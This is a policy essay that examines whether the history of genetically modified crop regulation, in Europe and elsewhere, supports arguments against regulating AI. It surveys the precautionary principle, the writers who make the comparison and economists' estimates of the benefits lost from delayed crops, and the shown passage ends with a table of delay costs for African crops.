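# The GM crop precedent as an argument against AI regulation, and its limits

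## The GM crop dispute and the precautionary principle

Opponents of AI regulation often cite genetically modified (GM) crops as a precedent. They argue that governments restricted the crops out of fear, that the feared harms did not appear, and that the restrictions left people with less income and food and perhaps led to deaths. They say governments that now restrict AI out of a similar fear will cause similar harm.

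Much of the harm from restricting or delaying a technology consists of forgone benefits, the gains people would have had from using it. For GM crops, economists have to estimate these benefits because farmers never planted the crops that would have produced them. The argument also treats the fear of GM crops as a false alarm, a warning that people acted on although the harm was not real. The opposite error is a missed warning, a real harm that nobody acted on in time.

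### What GM crops are

A GM crop is a crop whose genes scientists have changed by laboratory methods, usually by inserting DNA from another organism. Breeders had already altered plant genes for thousands of years by selecting and crossing plants. From the 1940s they also exposed plants to radiation or chemicals and kept the few useful mutants, a method that has produced more than 3,400 crop varieties, according to Kenneally and O'Farrell's *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation*.

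The two most common GM traits are insect resistance and herbicide tolerance. An insect-resistant crop carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which lets it make a protein that kills certain insects that eat it. A herbicide-tolerant crop survives a particular weedkiller, so farmers can spray the whole field and kill the weeds without killing the crop.

Regulators have had to decide which plants should come under special rules. A rule can be process-based, applying because of how a product was made, or product-based, applying because of what the product is or does. Canada uses product-based rules and reviews any "plant with novel traits", including one from conventional breeding. In the EU the main trigger is the laboratory method, so a plant with an inserted gene needs approval as a GM crop, while a plant bred with radiation does not. The European system is still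 a mixture of the two approaches, because the assessment that follows looks at the individual product, as Purnhagen and Wesseler point out in *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle*.

### The dispute from the 1990s to 2026

Farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina planted the first commercial GM crops in the mid-1990s. The area under GM crops worldwide grew from about 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to about 59 million in 2002. By 2019, farmers in 29 countries were growing them on about 190 million hectares, nearly all of it canola, maize, cotton and soy, according to *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology* by Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth.

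Europe at first seemed likely to follow. The EU approved an insect-resistant maize for cultivation in 1998, but some member states had already begun to ban GM products that the EU had cleared, and the EU authorised no new ones after October 1998. Lubieniechi and her co-authors, who are critics of the European rules, blame this on a run of food safety failures in the late 1990s and aggressive campaigns by environmental groups. A Canadian government *Chronology* records that in June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Six other governments called for "a thoroughly precautionary approach". The halt is usually called a de facto moratorium because no law ordered it.

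In 2001 the EU replaced its older law with Directive 2001/18, which names the precautionary principle in its first article. The directive requires pre-market authorisation, meaning that nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator has approved it. It took effect on 17 October 2002, but the halt continued. That day the EU's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said "I have stopped guessing when the moratorium would be lifted", according to a US statement carried by Times Higher Education (2003).

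In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the halt to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The American trade office argued that the halt rested on political concerns, not on any health or safety risk (Times Higher Education, *Biotech Crops*, 2006). The European side replied that it had a legitimate right to allow GM products onto the market only after carefully assessing their risks. The halt ended while the case was still running, when the European Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet corn for food use on 19 May 2004, the first new approval since 1998 (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*).

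The WTO panel ruled in September 2006, and people on both sides have since claimed that it decided more than it did. According to the WTO (2006) summary, the panel found that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, which the European side had denied. It found "undue delay" in the handling of 24 of the 27 products at issue. It also faulted the national bans because governments had not based them on proper risk assessments. Lubieniechi and colleagues overstate the ruling when they write that the WTO found no evidence for the EU's claims of risk. The panel did presume that the national bans lacked sufficient scientific evidence, but it "did not examine whether biotech products in general are safe or not", in the WTO's words, quoted in FoodNavigator-USA's *WTO GM food ruling ignores safety question* (2006). It also did not judge the EU's approval law, which the complainants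 had not challenged. The European side had invoked the precautionary principle to defend some national bans, but the panel declined to decide whether the principle is a general principle of law. It called that question "complex" and "unsettled", according to Sungjoon Cho's analysis for the American Society of International Law, *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*.

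Some governments in Africa and Asia also refused GM food or seed. Zambia turned away GM maize offered as food aid during the 2002 food crisis. India put an insect-resistant aubergine on hold in 2010, though farmers in neighbouring Bangladesh were growing one by 2014. The extent of Europe's responsibility for such decisions is disputed. According to the UN trade body UNCTAD, the United States told the WTO panel that the European halt had contributed to some developing countries' restrictions on trade and research, but this was the argument of one party to the case.

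Most recently, the EU partly relaxed its GM rules by adopting the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* on 17 June 2026. "New genomic techniques" is the EU's legal term for gene editing and similar methods. Edited plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding will be exempt from the GM rules. The old law will still cover plants with genes from species they could not cross with, and edited plants designed to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide, the two traits at the centre of the original dispute. According to the European Commission, the new rules apply only from 17 July 2028.

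The United States instead adopted a framework in 1986 that divided oversight of GM products among its existing food, farm and environment agencies, and it largely let farmers grow them. Kenneally and O'Farrell report that by 2013 American farmers were growing GM crops on over 70 million hectares, compared with less than 0.1 million in Europe, and that by 2025 GM seed accounted for more than 90% of American maize, cotton and soy.

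### Weak and strong versions of the principle

In its broadest sense, the precautionary principle is the idea that a lack of scientific certainty need not, or in strong versions must not, prevent action against a serious possible harm. Purnhagen and Wesseler trace its legal origins to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of German environmental policy in the 1970s. Later texts differ enough that two people can both endorse the principle and want opposite things.

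The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It provides that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It does not specify which measure to take, but a measure that costs far more than the value of what it protects would not be cost-effective.

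The strong version comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and reproduced its statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement drops both of Rio's limits. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, not only serious or irreversible ones, and it does not require measures to be cost-effective. It also puts the "burden of proof" on whoever proposes an activity, so the public no longer has to show that the activity is dangerous.

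The participants took this position because they thought ordinary risk assessment gives new products the benefit of the doubt and, when damage follows, leaves the victims with the hard task of proving what caused it. They were thinking of toxic chemicals and the ozone layer, where the usual failure had been to miss warnings.

Suppose a company applies to sell a new insect-resistant maize. One laboratory study suggests that the pollen may harm a butterfly living near the fields, and field trials to find out would take three years. A regulator following Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration first asks how serious the damage could be. If the butterfly is common and would soon recover, the principle does not apply. If it is rare, the regulator may not dismiss the danger merely because field data are missing, and has to look for a cost-effective measure. This might be a ban on planting within the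 butterfly's range, which would still let the company sell its seed everywhere else.

A regulator following Wingspread treats the threat of harm as grounds for precautionary measures and requires the company to show that the pollen is safe. The company cannot do so for three years, and in the meantime the regulator would naturally keep the seed off the market. Even a clean trial may not settle the matter, because opponents can then ask about other insects, and no trial covers them all. If the maize is harmless, farmers have lost at least three seasons to a false alarm. But if it harms insects that nobody thought to study, the Rio regulator has missed a warning that the Wingspread regulator might have caught.

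Critics of European policy usually have the strong version of the precautionary principle in mind. Lubieniechi and colleagues define precaution-based regulation as a system that denies approval whenever no one can guarantee zero risk. The EU's legal texts are milder, permitting protective action without requiring it. The EU's Court of Justice has held that where risks to health are uncertain, authorities "may" take protective measures without waiting for proof, and the general food law allows provisional measures while better evidence is gathered. Under pre-market authorisation, however, an applicant without evidence gets no approval, whatever the preamble says about precaution. Canada and the United States do not write the principle into their biotechnology rules, yet Purnhagen and Wesseler note that both make developers meet regulatory requirements before release. The wording of the principle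 therefore cannot by itself explain why GM crops fared so differently in Europe and North America.

Economists have tried to specify when it is worth waiting to introduce a technology. In the model that Purnhagen and Wesseler present, introducing a technology carries a cost that society cannot recover, and waiting a year reveals whether it will bring a benefit or a loss from then on. In an invented example, the cost is 100 and the first year's benefit is 110. The second year brings either a benefit of 200, with a probability of 90%, or a loss, with a probability of 10%, and society discounts that year by 5%. Waiting, and going ahead only if the technology will be beneficial, is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × (200 − 100), or 85.5. Going ahead at once is worth 10 for the first year plus 171 for the likely good outcome, less 0.095 times the possible loss. Waiting is therefore better only if the loss would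 exceed about 1,005, roughly ten times the original cost.

Raising the good outcome from 200 to 400 doesn't change that threshold, because someone who waits still collects the later gain if the news is good. Economists call this the "bad news principle". Given the odds and the first year's benefit, the case for delay depends on how bad the bad outcome could be. Purnhagen and Wesseler report that for several GM crops, including insect-resistant maize and a disease-resistant banana, known risks fall far short of the level that would justify waiting. They conclude that prompt introduction is consistent with the precautionary principle. But the method requires a numerical estimate of the worst case, and anyone who rejects that estimate has no reason to accept the result.

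### The AI rules in dispute

Opponents compare GM regulation with several kinds of AI rules. Some would place duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. California's governor vetoed a bill of this kind in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. Others deal with particular uses. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets heavier obligations for riskier uses, such as screening job applicants, and bans a few outright. Others would pause development. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, but no pause followed. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, base their case for regulation on the precautionary principle. They accept that scientists disagree on whether AI threatens human survival, but argue that international law already obliges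 states to act against the possibility. Their wording is close to Rio's, with its stress on irreversible harm, but they turn Rio's rule against using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay into a duty to regulate.

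## The argument, step by step, and who makes it

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden treat the mere possibility of catastrophe as grounds for regulating AI. People who cite GM crops reply that governments have acted on that kind of reasoning before, with poor results. Written out in full, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The early alarm over GM crops had little evidence behind it.
2. Governments built rules on that alarm, and the rules blocked large benefits.
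3. The feared harms did not appear.
4. Today's warnings about AI, and the rules that would follow from them, are of the same kind.
5. Governments should therefore withhold AI rules or keep them light.

The fear of GM crops was a false alarm only if the warnings lacked evidence and the harm did not occur. Both premises are needed because a warning can lack evidence and still turn out to be right. The absence of harm is informative here because farmers in North and South America planted the crops on a vast scale while Europe held back. It would prove little if strict rules had prevented the harm. The argument also requires that the rules caused people to go without the benefits, since a crop can also fail because it yields badly or because nobody wants to buy it.

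The fourth premise, which applies the lesson to AI, contains two claims. The first is that people who warn about AI have no better evidence than people who warned about GM crops had. The second is that AI rules would delay useful products, as Europe's approval rules for GM crops did. Someone can accept either claim without the other. A researcher who fears advanced AI, for example, may still think that the EU's AI Act mostly produces paperwork. The comparison between the two sets of rules also has some support from outside the campaign against AI rules. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a teaching text from the University of Texas, presents the AI Act as an official application of the precautionary principle.

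### Three conclusions that people run together

"Keep AI rules light" can mean at least three things, and the GM record does not support them equally.

Some opponents want no new rules now. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2023 that future AI may fail in new ways and need new controls, but that nobody can design those controls well before knowing what the failures look like. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) quoted his conclusion that "now is not the time to regulate A.I." Others say that existing law already covers the problem. Chisholm (2026) takes this view in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. Lind (2026) writes in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that the "rational position" is that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. He attributes this position to both President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade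 Commission under President Biden. It is doubtful that Khan holds it, because in the post Lind quotes, she says there is no AI exemption from existing law but also wants governments to pursue new efforts alongside enforcing it.

GM crops give this position limited support, because the American framework was in place about a decade before the first commercial plantings and the crops spread anyway. The American case does support assigning regulation to existing agencies. A more general objection to waiting is that a government that does not act has still made a decision. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) makes this objection by comparing waiting to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up.

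A second group objects to rules against hypothetical harms, regardless of when they are adopted. Daniel Castro, a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, said in 2019 that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. Someone who holds this view can support a new AI law now if it addresses a documented harm. The GM argument supports this objection most directly, since those who make it complain that governments gave up known benefits to avoid dangers that nobody had shown to be real.

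Others object to rules aimed at the technology itself, an old dispute between process-based and product-based regulation. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, proposed discarding every trigger for regulation that depends on a specific production technology, which would remove the vast majority of rules for engineered crops, microbes and livestock. Lind applies the same reasoning to AI. In his view, both people who want the industry to regulate itself and people who want a comprehensive new law mistakenly treat AI as a single technology, when it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. The bioethicist Alta Charo said on a Microsoft Research podcast (2025) that rules in her field, genome editing, cover applications of the technology and not the technology itself. Microsoft had invited her to look for lessons about governing AI, so this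 part of the biotechnology record also appeals to people who want AI rules and are deciding how to write them.

Someone can object to what a rule targets without believing that the danger is a false alarm. Even if some GM crop were dangerous, checking which crops were made with a laboratory method would be a poor way to identify it. Someone who makes this objection can also support very strict rules on dangerous uses.

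Three invented laws show how the three positions differ. Suppose investigators find a hiring program turning away qualified older applicants, and a legislature responds with a new law on automated hiring. Anyone who wants no new rules must object, but the law is compatible with the other two positions because the harm is real and the law concerns one use. Now suppose an existing medical law makes hospitals test diagnostic software before relying on it. Only those who want evidence of harm first must object, because the law guards against an injury no patient has suffered. The other two positions permit it because it isn't new and it concerns a use. People who hold any of the three positions would object to a new licence for training any frontier model, adopted for fear of a future catastrophe.

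### Writers who bring GM crops into the AI debate

*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a long ITIF report by Castro and Michael McLaughlin, comes closest to stating the whole argument. One paragraph cites national bans on GM crops as an example of the harm precaution does. Castro and McLaughlin say the bans raise food prices and add to greenhouse gas emissions, because farmers clear forest to make up for lower yields. They also say that delayed approvals in some African countries may have led to thousands of deaths, and that European bans held down the incomes of small African farmers. The report then discusses 11 AI policies they consider precautionary, including bans on self-driving cars, delivery robots, autonomous weapons and government use of facial recognition. Most of these policies deal with particular uses of AI, so Castro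 and McLaughlin mainly object to exaggerated fear, rather than to rules that target the technology as such.

They also accept regulation where market forces and existing law will not be enough and the possible harm is more than minor. Governments may regulate self-driving cars for safety, for example, but should not restrict them to protect drivers' jobs. They even accept the precautionary principle for nuclear power, because a mistake there could be catastrophic. Their case against AI precaution therefore depends on AI not carrying that kind of risk, which the GM record cannot settle. To support that claim, they quote an entrepreneur and a computer scientist who dismiss the idea of AI subduing humanity.

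Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy, discussed two cases in his 2019 essay *How Many Lives Are Lost Due to the Precautionary Principle?* One was Golden Rice, a GM crop that scientists engineered to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. He blamed activists and regulators for delaying it. The other case was Japan's retreat from nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Some readers took the essay as a rejection of all preemptive regulation, but Thierer replied on the Technology Liberation Front blog that he "certainly was not arguing that".

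Thierer distinguishes hard precaution, meaning outright prohibition, from the softer kind that regulators practise when they license aircraft and medicines. The soft kind delays products but lets some through, and he thinks it is justified for large aircraft and drugs. He would accept a ban only if the risk were highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic. He thinks a ban on all new AI for fear of a "Terminator scenario" would fail that test. He also names genetic editing as a candidate for preemptive controls, which is odd because he has just used Golden Rice as a warning against precaution.

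In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the list of conditions in Thierer's test ends with "or" instead of the earlier "and". If a risk must meet every condition, a one-in-20 chance of disaster doesn't justify a ban, however large the disaster, because it is not highly probable. If one condition is enough, any irreversible harm might qualify. Thierer does not discuss the difference, but he says that autonomous weapons pass the test and that some police profiling programs may too. For nearly everything else, he wants innovation to be the default, with lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law dealing with harm afterwards.

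His reason is that people learn what is wrong with a technology by using it. A regulator who bans trials to prevent a foreseen danger also prevents anyone from discovering the unforeseen ones. The Regulatory Review gives a fitting example from the early days of steam trains, when the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. But the example appears there in an argument for regulating AI with care, not for leaving it alone. It shows that regulators can focus on the wrong danger, but somebody still had to make the boilers safe.

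Henry Miller, who once ran the biotechnology office of the US Food and Drug Administration, makes the GM half of the argument in a 2023 piece for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The piece never mentions AI. Miller describes genetic modification as a continuum from ancient crossbreeding to modern gene editing, with the newest methods the most precise. He therefore thinks regulators have it backwards when they impose the heaviest rules on the most predictable techniques. He also denies that strict rules reassure the public. He argues that thirty years of heavy regulation have not calmed the critics, and that consumers reasonably infer that the most tightly regulated products are the least safe. If he is right, this could weaken the case for AI rules as a way to build public trust. But he doesn't test whether the rules caused the distrust or resulted from it.

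In 2023, the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin made a more specific comparison, between that year's March open letter calling for an AI pause and a January 2000 open letter about GM crops. The two letters are comparable as appeals, but the European halt began more than a year before the 2000 letter appeared, so the letter may have helped to prolong the halt but cannot have started it.

### Nuclear power as the more common example

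In the AI debates of 2025 and 2026, GM crops appear to be a secondary example, used much less than nuclear power, though nobody seems to have counted these comparisons. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* (2025) begins its historical warning with the antinuclear movement of the 1970s, then gives genetic engineering one sentence. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) also uses nuclear power as its example of public protest helping to slow a technology.

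The best-known attack on the principle, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, has the same emphasis. Andreessen is a declared accelerationist: he holds that AI development should go faster and that slowing it does more harm than good. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". But he uses nuclear power to argue against the precautionary principle, and his example of technology defeating hunger is the Green Revolution, which spread high-yielding crops from conventional breeding, not GM crops.

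In *It's time to jettison the precautionary principle*, an essay published by the newsletter Exponential View in November 2025, Williamson names AI, climate and biotech as fields in which Europe is cautious. His "clearest example" of harm from this caution, however, is Germany's closure of its nuclear plants. About 61% of German electricity came from zero-emission sources in 2024, and he cites an industry analysis estimating that the share would have been near 94% had the plants stayed open. On AI, he points to 38 million Indian farmers who received AI-powered monsoon forecasts as a sign of what people could lose if deployment is slow.

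Williamson is less hostile to caution than his title suggests. He praises the American drug reviewer who kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the US market by insisting on more data. His account of Japan's nuclear policy also differs from Thierer's. Thierer says the government abandoned nuclear energy, while Williamson says it shut its plants, rewrote its safety rules and then allowed restarts case by case, an approach he recommends to Europe. Because two critics of precaution draw opposite lessons from Japan, the example is a weak guide to AI policy without a close look at what the government did.

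In *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), Hanson argues against a global AI pause. Hanson claims that committees with the power to hold back a big change have "typically just blocked change indefinitely" rather than allowing it once it looked safe. When a blog reader asked for examples, a reply that appears to be from Hanson called nuclear energy "the classic example". Another comment listed 94 working reactors in the United States, 63 in China and 57 in France, and the reply was that the potential had been "vastly larger". The same exchange could arise over GM crops, because opponents blocked them in some places and for some purposes but never worldwide.

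One of Hanson's readers raised a harder problem. The evidence of what people lose when a technology is blocked comes from regions that held back while others went ahead. Under a global pause on AI, no region would go ahead, so there would be nothing to compare against. This problem also applies to the GM argument, because both the safety record and the estimates of lost income depend on countries that planted the crops.

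Nuclear power may be the more familiar example, but it fits the numbered argument less well than GM crops do. Reactors melted down at Chernobyl and Fukushima, so anyone citing nuclear power has to argue that the response was out of proportion to the harm. Critics of precaution can make a stronger claim about GM crops, which is that the harm never came. That may be why the rare writer who opens with GM crops is so confident. *The Coward's Epistemology* (Chip J, 2026) starts with children going blind for lack of Golden Rice and ends with AI speeding up drug discovery. It is a poor source on the facts, since it reports an estimated loss in India over about ten years as a yearly loss.

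Many opponents of AI rules use neither example. Lind compares the fear of AI with the reaction to Covid. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* treats the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as similar mistakes. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for an AI pause, the Cato Institute (2026) responded by directly listing the benefits that would be lost in medicine, new businesses, public services and farming.

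### The innovation principle

Critics of precaution have also proposed a rule of their own, the "innovation principle". Under it, governments would examine every policy for its effect on innovation, and drop, change or rethink any that would get in the way. The British science writer Matt Ridley, then a member of the House of Lords, described the principle in a 2017 newspaper column, *We must test legislation against whether it impedes innovation*. He credits it to the European Risk Forum, with backing from two European business associations. In 2014 the heads of 22 companies had asked the president of the European Commission to adopt it.

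European GM rules were one of Ridley's main examples. He wrote that approval had become so slow, uncertain and political that companies had stopped applying, and that European farmers relied more on pesticides because they lacked insect-resistant crops. He still wanted the new principle to complement the precautionary principle, which he credited with preventing future thalidomide tragedies. He also warned digital companies, which had so far faced relatively few restrictions, that the GDPR would soon apply to them.

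When Castro and McLaughlin applied the innovation principle to AI two years later, they gave it a different meaning. Ridley's version requires officials to find out how a rule would affect innovation. Castro and McLaughlin instead say that government should encourage new technologies by default and add guardrails where necessary, because most innovations help society and pose modest, reversible risks. Thierer treats this principle as another name for "permissionless innovation" and for the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", and sums up all three as the belief that innovation is innocent until proven guilty. That belief reverses the burden of proof in the Wingspread statement, whereas Ridley's requirement is compatible with either burden.

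The presumption rests on the record of past technologies. It is a sensible starting point for a new product that nobody knows anything specific about. It is much weaker when people have specific reasons to think a product is unlike the others, and the two sides disagree about whether AI is such a product. The check on laws commits its users to far less than the presumption does. For example, the European Commission took up the innovation principle in its AI policy in 2018, and the EU later passed the AI Act.

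### A warning about a transatlantic split

Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, drew a different lesson from the GM dispute. His article *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* opens by describing a technology that most scientists and policy elites consider safe, that American companies have largely brought to market, and that some commentators fear could cause a planet-wide catastrophe if used carelessly or maliciously. The description fits both GM crops and AI. Grotto warns that the United States and the EU could divide over AI as they did over the crops.

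That division was still deep in 2015. By then the United States had approved more than 100 GM crops with a single engineered trait and the EU fewer than 40, Kenneally and O'Farrell report. Grotto's concern does not depend on which side was right about the risks, because two large markets with different requirements for the same product can end up in a trade dispute even if both have sensible reasons.

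Some evidence suggests he was right to worry. In *Regulatory Tipping Point*, Fischer (2026) finds that regions have diverged drastically in how they regulate AI, with the EU and the United States as the main example. The Trump administration complained of Europe's "regulatory suffocation" in its National Security Strategy, while European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen insisted that Europe sets its own standards. Both remarks appear in the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, which also cautions that such stereotypes can hide priorities the two sides share.

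The EU and the United States are also less clearly divided on AI than they were on GM crops. The EU has delayed parts of the AI Act, as Chisholm notes. In the United States, legislators in dozens of states are working on AI laws, and President Trump has issued an executive order that seeks to override state rules in the name of national competitiveness.

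## What restrictions on GM crops cost

Castro, Thierer and Ridley all treat it as settled that caution over GM crops was expensive. Economists' low and high estimates of the cost can differ by a factor of four or more, even for a single crop in a single country. Much of that difference comes from their assumptions about how much land farmers would have planted with GM crops if allowed.

### How economists estimate forgone benefits

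Economists estimate forgone benefits by comparing what happened with a counterfactual, their best account of what would have happened without the restriction. For each year the restriction lasted, they usually multiply the gain per hectare by the area farmers would have planted. They then discount the later years, because people value money more the sooner they have it, and add up the results.

A hypothetical crop would earn farmers $50 more per hectare than the seed it replaces. Farmers would plant 100,000 hectares in the first year and add another 100,000 each year until they reach 400,000. Their gain would be $5 million in the first year, rising to $20 million from the fourth year on. Approving the crop a year late would cost farmers $5 million in each of the first four years and nothing after that, for a total of $20 million, or about $19 million discounted at 4% a year.

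The discounted loss would double if farmers eventually planted twice as much land with the crop, but would barely change if they adopted it twice as fast. *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler, Smart and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern with real crops. Its results depended much more on the adoption ceiling, the largest share of the land that farmers would ever plant, than on the speed of adoption. The ceiling also mattered more than assumptions about how supply and demand respond to prices.

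The largest possible loss from a restriction is hard to know before anyone has planted the crop. Policy Circle's *GM mustard delay has deepened India’s edible oil shortage* estimates that India lost 1.18 to 5.30 million tonnes between 2017 and 2025 by not growing GM mustard. The low estimate assumes that GM seed would have reached 30% of the mustard area and raised yields by 10%, while the high estimate assumes 50% of the area and a 25% yield gain.

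Economists also divide the total between farmers and consumers. A bigger harvest lowers the price, which passes part of the gain to people who buy food. Farmers without the new seed can lose money because they also have to sell at the lower price.

### What farmers gain per hectare

The gain per hectare is easier to study, because millions of farmers have planted GM crops. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies of GM soybean, maize and cotton. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22%, cut pesticide use by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%, after allowing for the higher price of the seed. Yields rose because the plants lost less to insects and weeds, not because their potential yield was higher.

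Those averages combine two different types of crop. Insect-resistant crops raised yields by about 25% and cut pesticide use by 42%. Herbicide-tolerant crops raised yields by 9% and did not reduce pesticide use, though farmers spent less on it because the weedkiller was cheaper. The estimated average profit gain from herbicide tolerance was 64%, but the true figure could be anything from a 25% loss to a 153% gain.

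Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones, and profit gains were about 60 points higher. Pests do more damage in the tropics, and poorer farmers have fewer other ways to control them. Seed was also cheaper in developing countries, where companies had not patented most of the crops.

Klümper and Qaim found no significant difference between the results of studies with and without industry funding, although critics often suspect that industry money inflates results. Studies in peer-reviewed journals did report yield gains 12 percentage points higher than other studies. This could mean that journals reject unimpressive results, but Klümper and Qaim think it more likely that reports by campaign groups understated the gains. They couldn't fully settle the question, because many of the studies lacked the measure of statistical uncertainty that the usual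 test for publication bias requires.

A later review, *Impact of genetically engineered maize on agronomic, environmental and toxicological traits* (Pellegrino, Bedini and colleagues, 2018), found that GM maize raised yields by 10.1%, compared with 18.1% in the maize data that Klümper and Qaim used. Pellegrino and colleagues suggest that the older figure is higher because it includes reports from outside the academic journals. But Klümper and Qaim found that such reports give lower yields, so leaving them out should have raised the estimate. Using the lower figure nearly halves the extra maize in any calculation of forgone harvests.

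Most of the pooled studies also used surveys to compare farmers who had chosen GM seed with farmers who had not. If skilled or well-off farmers adopt first, part of the difference in yield comes from the farmer and not the seed. Klümper and Qaim report slightly larger yield gains in studies that adjusted for other differences between farms, which is reassuring. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and skill is hard to measure.

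### Insect-resistant aubergine in Bangladesh and India

A randomised trial avoids the problem, because chance decides who gets the seed. *The Impacts of GM Foods* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in Bangladesh of GM insect-resistant aubergine (also called eggplant or brinjal). The fruit and shoot borer, an insect, attacks the crop so heavily that surveys have recorded Bangladeshi farmers spraying between 23 and 140 times a season. A public research institute had bred the GM varieties, so no company controlled the seed.

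An earlier paper on the trial, *Economic and Health Impacts of Genetically Modified Eggplant* (2019), describes the design. A survey firm drew lots to assign GM aubergine to 100 villages and a conventional variety to another 100, with six farmers in each village. All 1,200 farmers had agreed beforehand to grow either kind on a plot of 0.04 hectares. Both groups received seedlings, training, visits from agricultural officers and about $25 worth of fertiliser, netting and posts. The groups were treated differently only in the seed they received and some extra instruction for the GM group.

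The GM aubergine plots yielded 51% more. Pesticide costs fell by 37.5%, or $85 per hectare, and net revenue rose by 128%, partly because farmers threw away less fruit due to damage and got a better price for the rest. Among farmers with chronic conditions consistent with pesticide poisoning, those growing GM aubergine were 11.5 percentage points less likely to report a symptom.

This is the best evidence that a GM food crop can greatly help poor farmers, though it covers only one winter season in four districts. The researchers chose districts with good roads and busy markets, and compared the GM crop with a single conventional variety. A farmer who already grows a better variety than that one, or who cannot easily sell a larger harvest, would gain less.

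In India, a similar aubergine from the seed company Mahyco had passed its scientific reviews and won approval from the statutory committee for GM crops, but the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, suspended its release in February 2010. The Genetic Literacy Project, an advocacy site that favours GM crops, blames political pressure. *Potential Benefits of Bt Brinjal in India* (Kumar, Lakshmi Prasanna and Wankhade, 2011), based on research funded by Ramesh's ministry, estimated what the crop would have been worth. In Indian field trials, the GM hybrids yielded 37% more than the same hybrids without the added gene and needed 42% less insecticide.

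Kumar and colleagues estimated that India would gain 5.8 billion rupees a year (then roughly $125 million) if GM seed reached 15% of the aubergine crop, and 23.9 billion rupees if it reached 60%. About two-thirds of the gain would have gone to consumers through lower prices. They note that the adoption rates were their own assumptions. These were least reliable for eastern India, which grew about two-thirds of the aubergines in their data. Farmers there mostly saved their own seed or used cheap non-hybrid varieties, whereas Mahyco was offering hybrids, which farmers have to buy again for each planting.

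The Bangladesh trial makes the Indian yield figures more believable, but it can't show how many Indian farmers would have bought the seed, because the researchers gave it to farmers who had already agreed to grow it. Even at the lowest adoption rate, though, India lost a meaningful sum each year on a vegetable that takes up far less land than the main food crops.

Farmers sometimes plant GM crops despite a ban. Unauthorised herbicide-tolerant cotton covered 24% to 30% of India's cotton area in the 2025–26 season, according to a study backed by the seed industry and described in *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026). Where seed spreads illegally, estimates of the loss from a ban will be too high if they assume nobody planted the crop. But farmers who plant illegal seed have no guarantee of its quality and no recourse if the crop fails.

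India has still not settled its policy. In 2020 the government permitted trials of two Indian-developed strains of GM aubergine, but *The net loser is the farmer* (Sud, 2020) noted that the bar on releasing new GM products remained. A panel of ministers began reviewing GM food crops in February 2026, and analysts still described the government as undecided that December (*India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts*, 2026). A month earlier, the trade minister, Piyush Goyal, had said that India would never allow imports of GM products (*India will never allow imports of genetically modified products*, Business Standard, 2026).

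### Delayed crops in Africa

Wesseler and colleagues applied the method to three African food crops: insect-resistant cowpea, insect-resistant maize and a disease-resistant cooking banana. They assumed farmers would plant GM seed on 40% of the land after 20 years, and discounted at 4% a year. They counted lower food prices, higher farm incomes and less stunting, which is when children are too short for their age because of poor food or health. The two figures in each range below come from different ways of estimating how much the extra food would reduce stunting.

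| Country and crop | Cost of a one-year delay ($ million) | Cost of a ten-year delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Benin, cowpea | 2.0–2.4 | 17–20 |
| Niger, cowpea | 14.8–14.9 | 124–126 |
| Nigeria, cowpea | 33–47 | 279–392 |
| Kenya, maize | 22–50 | 184–419 |
| Uganda, banana | 57–97 | 479–819 |

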